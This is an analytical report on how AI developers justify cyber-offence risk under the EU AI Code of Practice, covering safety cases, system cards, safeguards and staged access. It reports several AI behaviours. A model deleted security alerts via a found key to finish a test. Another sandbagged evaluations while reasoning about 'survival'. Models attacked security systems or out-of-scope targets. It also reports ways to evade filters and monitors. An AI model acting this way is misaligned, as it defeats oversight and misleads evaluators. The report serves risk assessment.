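OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of shared capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones. Their proposal supports the objection because OpenAI currently sets its own tiers and has been put at a disadvantage by pausing alone.

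OpenAI's proposal would not yet give the AI Office a cyber threshold. Its main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is not directly related to the ability to break into networks. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones the company published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

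A shared tier for cyber offence could start from a measure closer to METR's hours of expert work, with a common set of private test networks so that scores from different companies are comparable. Providers would still disagree about how much harm to accept at each level, but the AI Office could at least see when one company released a model with safeguards that another had judged too weak for the same measured capability.

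## Arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause serious cyber harm

In an inability argument, the provider shows that its model lacks the skill to cause serious cyber harm. This is the simplest reason for accepting a model's risk, because the provider does not have to prove that the model's refusals are robust or that its customers are honest. Providers of more capable models need a different argument. In a control argument, the provider concedes that the model may have the skill and shows that safeguards prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the provider shows that the model would consistently behave well even though it could do harm.

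In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched an inability argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divided the claim into "capability red lines" that the model must not cross, but did not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems. The following month, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published the first full inability argument for cyber-attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Developers already relied largely on inability, often without spelling out the argument, and the team wanted to make each step explicit so that others could challenge it.

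### From scenario to conclusion

A developer using the template makes a series of claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The developer also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The chain below follows Goemans and colleagues' example, with invented test scores.

1. List the harmful scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer must test at least the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. In the example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, tries to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
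2. Reduce each scenario to test tasks. The developer chooses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. It also gives them to people who don't have the model, to learn what the scores mean. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% and apprentices solve 35%.
3. Show that the model fails under strong elicitation. The developer tests the model as an agent working alone, as an agent that gets occasional hints from a person, and as an assistant to non-expert volunteers. It improves the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain. Suppose the final scores are 12%, 18% and 22%.
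4. Conclude that the model gives no dangerous uplift. All three scores are below the apprentices' 35%. A model that cannot help with the easiest scenario is unlikely to help with harder ones, so the developer considers the cyber risk acceptable.

This chain covers only attacks that use known techniques, because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to show that it monitors for them, will revise its safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly. Even a full inability argument therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release.

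### Where each step can fail

The list of scenarios may be incomplete, for example because governments keep some methods of attack secret. The inference from easy scenarios to hard ones is also doubtful, because it assumes that an expert needs a more capable model than a beginner does. An expert can often use faulty exploit code that a beginner could not repair, so a model might fail to help the data analyst and still save the ransomware group in the hospital scenario days of work.

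In the invented example, the volunteers' success rate rose from 10% to 22% with the model. The developer still reports no uplift, because Goemans and colleagues define uplift as reaching the level of a more skilled attacker. This definition also misses a group that stays at the same level but attacks five times as many hospitals. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks. The gap is serious under the Code because Appendix 1.4 expressly mentions attack scaling.

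The test tasks may not represent the scenario. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on, and separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may not show what the model can do when it combines the two. The human scores are also uncertain, because volunteers in a study lack a criminal's motives and may give up sooner.

A recorded failure can also depend on a detail of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model had to get past detection software on a simulated network. The model set off too many alerts, then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model kept trying similar tricks without success, and OpenAI recorded a failure. The failure shows that the model could not get past the repaired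 network, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a hospital, because real networks also contain forgotten keys.

Weak elicitation can also make a model look less capable than it is. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex and two older models for OpenAI. On simulated network attacks, the new model succeeded in 86% of runs and the older GPT-5.2-Thinking in 100%. Irregular ran the older model in its own agent software and the new one in OpenAI's, which may explain part of the gap. The new model also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and would have scored lower if Irregular had not restarted it.

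A state may be able to get more capability out of the model than any tester, for instance by training it on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively, so that the model would still not be dangerous if real attackers got moderately more out of it than testers did. In the example, the developer might set its limit at 20% instead of 35%, and the argument would then fail because the volunteers' 22% exceeds the limit.

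The model might also hide its skill, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo did not find this in hacking tests, but a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging as speculative.

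Small doubts about each step add up. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of five claims: that its scenarios are complete, the tasks suitable, the human scores accurate, the elicitation strong and the model not sandbagging. If the five are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. One false claim would invalidate the proof that the model is safe, but would not mean that the model is dangerous. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and its designers recommend adding probabilities in future versions.

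### Short versions in system cards

When a developer releases a model, it may describe the model's tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. In 2025, OpenAI used system cards to make a shorter inability argument. It tested a model's hacking skill and reported that the model fell below OpenAI's High threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025) calls the model "very capable" in cybersecurity but says that it "does not reach" the High threshold. The evidence came from professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the CVE-Bench benchmark of web application flaws, OpenAI's own cyber range and outside tests by Irregular. OpenAI also expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

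In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. The model succeeded in 87% of attempts on CVE-Bench, according to figures OpenAI published in February 2026, and passed 8 of 15 exercises on the cyber range. OpenAI said it had kept the model below High because the model did not operate consistently enough.

Both verdicts are based on the argument that serious attacks require several skills at once. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by the routes in its High definition, and found that each had required the attacker to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI therefore regarded excellent results in all three areas as necessary for High, though not sufficient, so a model that fell short in any one area stayed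 below the threshold.

This argument is reasonable for a model that attacks alone, but much weaker for one that works with people. The ten professionals in the hospital scenario can supply the consistency that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked and leave the search for exploits to the model. To rule out that risk, OpenAI would have to show that the skills the model does have would be little help to such a group.

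The cyber range results also look less reassuring on closer inspection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of the 15 exercises in the February comparison, but OpenAI had added four of those exercises for the newer model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9 of the other 11, so most of the evidence of its limits comes from exercises that OpenAI introduced after its release.

A pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. If a model failed all 16, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two exercises that its predecessor had passed, which suggests either that chance affected the results or that models do not gain skills in a fixed order. If skills have no fixed order, a model that fails one exercise could still pass a harder one, contrary to the template's assumption.

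### How the Code differs

Besides comparing a model with a threshold, a signatory to the Code has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm under Measure 3.4. Suppose a model below the threshold raises the success rate of 400 yearly attacks on hospitals from 5% to 6%. The four additional successful attacks, at €4 million each, would cost €16 million a year. A risk estimate includes this added risk, which an inability argument omits. The signatory may still accept the risk but has to explain why.

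Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because they thought that converting test scores into a numerical risk would suggest a precision that nobody had achieved. The Code partly addresses this concern by allowing estimates in words. But even a signatory that writes "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" has considered how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, which a statement such as "does not reach High" leaves out.

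The short arguments also deal mainly with misuse, whereas Samwald and colleagues count the model's own propensities among the sources of risk. Appendix 1.3 lists several such propensities, including lawlessness, resistance to a change of goals, power-seeking and "colluding" with other models. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the model's propensities.

Showing that a model cannot carry out an attack would, in principle, also rule out attacks it starts on its own initiative, but the tests usually measure how much the model helps an outsider. An agent that works inside a company may already have an administrator's password, and then it needs little hacking skill to delete backups or copy private data. To rule out unprompted attacks this way, a developer would need tests that start from the access its customers will give the model.

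The Code also requires a signatory to involve independent evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies, and Measure 7.2 requires it to explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision. OpenAI voluntarily had Irregular test both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, so its arguments did not rest solely on internal evidence. Whether outside testing is voluntary or required, the developer still makes the decision.

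Two sets of tests on Astra show why outside evidence matters. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's later simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differed, and AISI used a pre-release version of Astra, so both results may be correct. But a reader who had only OpenAI's result would conclude that Astra was the safer of the two in this respect.

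A verdict in a system card describes a model on its release date. In other industries, a company keeps a safety case current from the start of development until it retires the system, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The Code follows this tradition. Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and Measure 7.6 requires it to update the Model Report if one of them occurs.

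For the model in the worked chain, the developer could name at least four such conditions:

- somebody gets more than 35% on the test tasks with new tools or further training;
- the developer connects the model to a tool it did not have in the tests;
- investigators find that criminals used it, or a similar model, in a serious attack;
- researchers show that the test tasks are a poor guide to real attacks.

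The argument is easier to check because the developer has said in advance what would prove it wrong. The full 2024 template similarly includes monitoring and a protocol for revision, so in this respect the Code is closer to it than to the short arguments in system cards.

Finally, system cards are public, but the Code does not require them, and the developer decides what to include. The text of OpenAI's February card, for example, gives scores but not the numerical thresholds OpenAI compared them with. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report even if the results are unflattering. However, Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Most of the report may therefore never become public, and outside researchers could learn less from it than from a good system card.

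### Ruling out the risk with a simpler method

Under the Code, a signatory can still argue that its model is not capable enough to cause serious cyber harm. In recital (a), Samwald and colleagues recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced measures. A signatory that can rule out the risk this way may avoid a large programme of tests, but it still has to assess cyber offence.

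"Conclusively" is a demanding standard, because even hundreds of failed attacks on one simulated network would not rule out success on another. The recital fits best where a simple fact about the model is enough to answer the question. Suppose a company trains a very large model that turns text into video and cannot write text or code, or operate tools. A short series of tests could establish these limits, and testing the model on a 32-step attack on a cyber range would add nothing. The company would still have to consider whether criminals could use fake videos of executives to get into corporate networks.

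A signatory cannot use the recital if its own results leave the matter open, because the recital applies only to risks that the company has conclusively ruled out. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out High capability for GPT-5.3-Codex would not meet that standard.

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory may argue that its model's risk is acceptable because the model is not capable enough to reach the tier at which serious harm becomes likely. The signatory then needs evidence that serious harm begins at that tier and not well below it. Signatories often assume this in the short arguments in their system cards.

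### A small model under Appendix 2

Appendix 2 allows a relative version of the argument. A signatory can show that its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", instead of showing that it is incapable of serious harm.

A company put a large model on the EU market in May 2025. It now wants to release a small one that costs less to run. Even a small model can exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the company trains it on enough data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 60 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

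The large model can serve as the reference because it was on the market before the Code appeared, the company developed it and knows it well, and nobody has reasonable grounds to consider its risk unacceptable. The company then runs three light benchmarks on both models:

| Test | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | 45% | 31% |
| Attacks on flawed web applications | 38% | 24% |
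| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 9 | 5 |

The small model scores lower on every test, by more than measurement error could explain. It therefore qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence, provided the company offers it through the same service, with the same safeguards and similar limits on use, and foresees no materially different scenario.

The company then does not have to use outside evaluators for cyber offence before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards to study that risk. If the model also qualifies for its other systemic risks, the company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to write scenarios, run its own tests on the model, estimate the risk and send the AI Office a Model Report. In that report, it must justify its choice of reference model and show that the new model meets the conditions.

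Lower scores are not enough if the small model is much cheaper. Suppose the large model breaks into a certain type of server in 4% of attempts, at €20 per attempt, and the small one in 2%, at €1 per attempt. A successful break-in costs an attacker €500 on average with the large model and €50 with the small one, so a criminal with a fixed budget could break into ten times as many servers with the small model. This is a materially different scenario. To rely on Appendix 2, the company would need a strict limit on use, or some other reason why attackers could not exploit the lower price.

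The same applies if the company publishes the small model's weights but kept the large model's private. Anyone could then remove the small model's safeguards, so the two products would no longer be similar.

In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter named OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the EU market. Under the rule, a model that was at the frontier in spring 2025 can therefore count as safe without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise. A serious attack using that model could provide such grounds. If the model loses its reference status, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The signatory's newer model can stay on the market in the meantime if its own risk remains acceptable.

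GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates why a frontier model would normally fail the comparison. It passed 12 of the 15 cyber range exercises, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. It was also the first model that could reliably manage an attack over an unstable connection, which OpenAI regarded as a sign of better long-term control. The differences on other tests might be small enough to disregard. The two models did about equally well on capture-the-flag exercises, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

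A new flagship model could in theory qualify if it improved only at something like translation, but developers compete on programming, tool use and the ability to work for hours without help, all of which also help with hacking.

### The frontier moves past the argument

OpenAI's public statements show how quickly inability ceased to be a credible argument for its best models:

| Date | Model | OpenAI's conclusion |
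|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Does not reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot rule out High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical |

The first two statements were only 79 days apart. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", test results that indicate a model may have reached High. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but treated it as High as a precaution. Altman went further on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

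Some evidence pointed towards limited capability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the exercises in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks under realistic constraints. A developer that wanted to avoid the High safeguards could have emphasised that result. OpenAI instead relied on the evidence of greater capability, as a signatory should under the Code's safety margin.

Astra followed the same pattern in August, but much faster. OpenAI concluded from evaluations run over the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. By September it had direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in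 the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it.

In tests led by human experts, Astra also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. A few such successes are enough to refute a claim that a model lacks these capabilities, which no number of failures could fully prove.

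When OpenAI released Astra, it no longer relied on the argument that the model was not capable enough to cause serious cyber harm. It let only a small group of trusted testers use the model's strongest cyber functions, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

It is fair to say that inability arguments worked here, since OpenAI set a threshold, tested each model against it and changed its conclusion when the results changed. That is a good reason to keep capability tests. But a company that starts designing strong safeguards only after its inability argument fails would have had very little warning, with less than three months between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's November 2025 forecast was therefore useful, perhaps more so than its verdict on the model.

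OpenAI also set the thresholds itself, and the chronology does not show when other companies' models reached a similar level. Results from AISI's cyber range independently support the general trend, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both completed the range's corporate network attack in spring 2026.

### Models for which inability remains plausible

The argument remains strongest for models that lack a basic requirement for hacking, such as the video model that cannot write code. It is also plausible for text models far behind the frontier. Because the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed, it can cover a growing number of models that were expensive to train but are now much weaker than the best ones. Their providers can test them with tools and methods that researchers developed for much stronger models, which makes a low score more convincing.

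Being one year behind the frontier is probably not enough to show that a model can't cause serious cyber harm. A model that matched the frontier of late 2025 would resemble GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI placed below High but close to it. Its provider would need a wide safety margin and would still have to consider how the model could help skilled attackers. The argument is safer for a model that fails most professional-level exercises even with the best current tools, and that gives criminals little more help than much older models do.

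A developer can also make an inability argument about a capable model if the model falls below a higher capability tier. In February 2026, OpenAI could no longer claim that its best model was below High, but it could still argue that the model was below Critical and did not need the strictest safeguards. After Astra reached Critical, there was no higher public tier for which OpenAI could make that argument.

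Developers also use weaker models as part of their safeguards. When OpenAI's monitors detected suspicious cyber activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI redirected high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which its *Cyber Safety* describes as less capable in this field. This helps only to the extent that the substitute is worse at what the attacker wants to do. Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Thinking succeeded in every run of its network attack exercises, which is a reason to test the substitute as carefully as the model it replaces.

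Providers that publish a model's weights need the widest margin, because other people can keep training the model and improving its tools, and the provider cannot recall copies if one proves dangerous. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a safety case for an open model to cover a longer period. A provider could start by training its own model on hacking tasks, with roughly the budget of the attackers in its scenarios, and then checking whether the model still fails the tests.

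## Showing that safeguards and restricted access make the risk acceptable

A provider that can no longer show inability must make a control argument, which depends on its safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires these to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and to suit the way the provider releases the model. A refusal that stops ordinary customers does not meet this standard if the ransomware group in the hospital scenario can bypass it in an afternoon.

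Samwald and colleagues give examples of safeguards but do not make any of them compulsory. These are the most relevant to cyber offence:

- filtering the training data, for instance to remove collections of attack code;
- filtering what users send to the model and what it sends back, often with classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
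- staged access, which means offering the model only to vetted users at first, widening access gradually, or holding back the weights for a time;
- giving other people tools to reduce the risk, such as software that helps hospitals find and repair flaws.

### The comparison with the unprotected model

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's decision depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. The video model that cannot write code needs few such tests. A model like Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, needs thorough testing because the justification for accepting its risk depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

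The provider has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely they are to become less effective. It can answer the first question by testing the safeguards with prepared requests. For the second, it needs skilled people to try to defeat the safeguards, and a record of what happened to earlier ones. For the third, it needs a forecast, which it could base on how long the safeguards of its previous models lasted.

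Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited. The table continues the hospital example with invented figures for the safeguards.

| | Without the model | Model fully elicited, no safeguards | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, two attempts each a year | 200 | 300 | 210 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 5.5% |
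| Yearly loss from ordinary attacks | €80 million | €192 million | €92 million |
| Yearly chance of the €20 billion event | 0 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Total expected yearly loss | €80 million | €292 million | €102 million |

In the table, the safeguards remove almost 90% of the €212 million that the model would otherwise add, but most of that reduction depends on stopping skilled attackers. If the safeguards still deter 90 of the 100 new groups but the experienced groups learn to get round them, the chance of success returns to 8%, the chance of the rare event returns to 0.5%, and the total rises to about €234 million. Tests with amateurs would therefore provide little evidence about most of the protection.

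The Model Report must also describe the safeguards' limitations. For instance, Samwald and colleagues write that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to recognise.

### Why cyber is hard to safeguard

Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, so a provider can refuse nearly all such requests without turning away many legitimate users. But security professionals look for flaws and write exploits every day. Companies pay them to attack the companies' own networks before criminals do, and a software maker often needs a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is serious. The hospital's IT department and the ransomware group could send a model the same question about the same gateway.

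Refusing all of these requests would deprive defenders of a tool, while skilled attackers would carry on with the ones they already have. Recital (f) of the Code encourages more precise methods that address a risk while preserving beneficial capabilities, and acknowledges that they take more technical effort.

An attack also consists of many small tasks, most of which are ordinary IT work, such as listing the machines on a network, writing scripts that copy files and checking where the backups are. If an attacker asks for help with one task at a time, a filter that judges each request separately may not block any of them. The provider can look at a whole conversation or at everything an account has done, but it must then keep and analyse more of its customers' data. It still cannot see the tasks that the attacker gives to another company's model.

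The sender's identity gives a provider information that the text of a request lacks. If the provider knows that a request comes from the maker of the gateway, it can allow much more. This is the main argument for staged access in cybersecurity, though a vetted company can still have a dishonest employee or lose a password.

### What the evidence can show

A filter's two error rates are the share of legitimate requests it blocks and the share of attackers' requests it misses. Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would miss five attackers' requests and block about 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. If the provider set it to block less readily, it might block only 1,000 legitimate requests but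 miss 20 from attackers.

A signatory should report the rates of both missed attacks and false refusals at the setting it uses in its product, because a filter can miss no attacks by refusing every request or avoid false refusals by refusing none. It should also break down the false refusals by type of user, since the rate could be 1% across all customers but 30% among hospital security staff.

Because attackers can divide their work, the provider also has to measure missed attacks over whole operations. If an attack takes 30 requests and the filter independently flags 5% of them, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. But if the filter also flags 1% of harmless requests, by the same calculation it will flag about 26% of honest users who send 30 requests. An attacker whose requests look like ordinary work would be flagged no more often than those users.

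Several safeguards together are stronger than the best one alone only if they fail for different reasons. If refusals miss 20% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, then 2% of attacks would get past both if their errors were independent. If the same disguise works against both, as many as 10% could get through. A signatory therefore needs to test the safeguards together rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

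The time determined attackers need to defeat a safeguard is more informative than a percentage. Suppose 20 testers spend 40 hours each and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of similar testers could still succeed in that time. The testers' 800 hours are also far fewer than the ransomware group's, since ten professionals working full time for three months have about 4,800. Once the group finds a method, it can use it repeatedly or sell it.

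How quickly the provider repairs a broken safeguard also matters. If somebody finds a new way round it every 60 days and the provider closes the gap in three days, attackers have a working method 5% of the time, or 25% if the repair takes 15 days. Repair times help show whether safeguards will remain effective, which Appendix 3.3 covers and a test before release cannot establish.

### Claude Mythos Preview

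In April 2026, Anthropic chose a strict form of staged access for Claude Mythos Preview, giving the model only to a limited number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The system card reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's web page for the access programme, lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

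Anthropic began by restricting access among its own staff. It worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February. Outside groups, including government organisations, later tested the model for cyber risks and the other three risks that the Code specifies, and Anthropic took their results into account.

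Inside the programme, the safeguards relied more on trust. According to *Project Glasswing*, a third party's summary of the system card (not Anthropic's page of the same title), classifiers monitored partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. This avoids false refusals for defenders, but it also means that someone who took over a partner's account could use the model until Anthropic noticed. If each of 50 organisations had a hypothetical 1% yearly chance of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one did so in a year would be about 40%. A signatory would have to include account takeover in its risk model.

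A legal commentary published by Mondaq describes the programme as the kind of staged access the Code suggests, and the programme does match one of the examples in Measure 5.1. However, Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Measure 4.2 of the Code is stricter. If a model's risk is acceptable only because few people can use it, the provider must keep access restricted until other safeguards are enough to keep the risk acceptable.

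Anthropic's overall conclusion is that catastrophic risks "remain low", but the summary behind it covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, with no separate entry for people who use the model to hack. Anthropic discusses cyber capabilities elsewhere in the card. It also admits that it found oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it is not confident it has found all such problems. Under the Code, this uncertainty would be a reason for a wider safety margin.

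An outside reader can compare Anthropic's claims about capability with AISI's published results on its simulated network. The access controls are much harder to check. The programme's page does not name the 40 or more additional organisations or explain how Anthropic vetted them, and outsiders cannot see what the partners ask the model to do. They can confirm individual software flaws once developers release fixes, but this is evidence of the programme's benefit and does not show whether anyone has misused it.

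In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and limited the more sensitive Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. The company said it had been developing safeguards for such models since April. Restricting access first was sensible because it gave Anthropic time to build protections for a wider release, but the time spent does not show that the protections work.

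### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI let only its trusted testers use Astra's strongest cyber functions and gave other customers a version with classifiers. Attackers first had to gain access to Mythos Preview, but they could use Astra as ordinary customers, so the justification for accepting Astra's risk depends much more on how well its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

OpenAI's and AISI's tests of unprompted attacks by Astra, described earlier, do not show how long a skilled person would need to obtain the restricted functions from the public version. To measure this, OpenAI would need to run the same attack tasks with the safeguards on and off, using testers with the time and skill of the ransomware group.

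Outsiders with an ordinary account can see what the public version refuses, and could estimate how often it wrongly refuses by asking it a set of legitimate security questions. They cannot test the functions OpenAI withheld, inspect how it chose its testers, or count the attacks its classifiers missed. A low number of known incidents could mean that the safeguards work or that nobody detected the failures.

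The restricted version needs its own assessment too. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to describe each version it offers, including differences in safeguards and risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on standard releases and given less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes. The same neglect would be serious in cybersecurity, because trusted users receive the most dangerous version. OpenAI's later release of GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers makes this assessment more important, since attackers could gain access to the model through any additional customer.

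### European defenders without access

All eleven outside partners that Anthropic named are headquartered in the United States. The 40 or more organisations it did not name may include European ones, so the list does not show that the programme excluded Europe.

European hospitals still benefit indirectly, because they run software from several of the named partners. PYMNTS, citing Anthropic, reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software by 22 May. A patch from Microsoft or Cisco protects a hospital in Lyon as well as one in Chicago, if the hospital installs it.

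The indirect benefit is smaller for software used mainly by European organisations, such as a regional patient-record system whose maker has no access to the model. A hospital outside the programme also cannot use the model to check its own configuration, which may be its weakest point. A published patch can briefly raise the risk, because it draws attackers' attention to a flaw that slow organisations have not yet fixed.

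The European Commission has responded with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, intend to write a "European blueprint" setting conditions for public and private organisations to access advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. The Commission also plans an EU capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity, which should begin work in 2027. The plan suggests that the Commission considers lack of access a problem, but it does not measure how many attacks European organisations suffered as a result.

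A provider that claims credit for helping defenders should be able to say which ones it helped. In the hospital example, restricted access lowers the risk by keeping criminals out, and lowers it further only if the hospital or its suppliers benefit from the access defenders are given. Wider access for European defenders would increase that benefit but also create more accounts for criminals to steal. The Code leaves the provider to weigh these two effects, and the provider has little reason to value the safety of hospitals that are not its customers.

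### Open-weight models

Until the blueprint exists, the Commission advises organisations to find and repair flaws using the AI they can already get, including open-source models. A hospital can download an open-source model and run it on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company, but criminals can also download these models and run them privately.

Users can strip out an open-weight model's refusals and run it unmonitored, so the "with safeguards" column in its Model Report should differ little from the "fully elicited" column, unless the provider can show that the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Measure 5.1 explicitly includes such fine-tuning attacks.

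A provider can still reduce the risk by removing attack material from the training data, although a model that becomes good at programming may learn much of the skill anyway. It can also give software makers early access and delay publishing the weights until they have fixed the flaws the model found. Samwald and colleagues list this kind of delay among their examples. The security duties in Commitment 6 end for a model once the provider publishes its weights, because there is no longer a secret to protect, but the provider must still assess cyber offence.

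The leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, according to a 2026 estimate. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, the best closed models can complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the leading open models can. The lag also suggests that an open model could match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and November of that year. The lag is an average over tests, so an open model might catch up sooner on some skills and later on others.

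On this estimate, staged access gives defenders a few months. Software makers would have to fix more than 80 flaws a day to repair 10,000 in four months, or almost 50 a day to do it in seven. Customers would then have to install the repairs. The extra time is valuable if defenders use it, but a provider cannot treat restricting its own model as a permanent reduction in risk. Its forecast should estimate when attackers could get similar help from a model that no one can withdraw.

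### Marginal-risk clauses

A provider may object that its safeguards no longer achieve much once attackers can use another provider's model. Some safety policies contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets the provider relax its safeguards if a comparable model with weaker safeguards is already available. Marginal risk is the risk that the provider's own decision would add to the existing risk. The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, described earlier, is an example.

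The AI Office discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it set up that February to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August, according to the German magazine Digital Magazin. In *Dispatch from Brussels*, written for the British trade association techUK, Maiziere (2026) reports the Office's position that a provider may rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards for evidence and procedure. He warns techUK's members that this makes the clause considerably narrower than people sometimes assume. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* also reports the "exceptional circumstances" condition.

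Digital Magazin also reports that a provider must document which rival model it uses for comparison and which checks it will still carry out, and that the Office may reject the evidence. The other two accounts do not mention these conditions, so they may be the magazine's interpretation, though they are reasonable.

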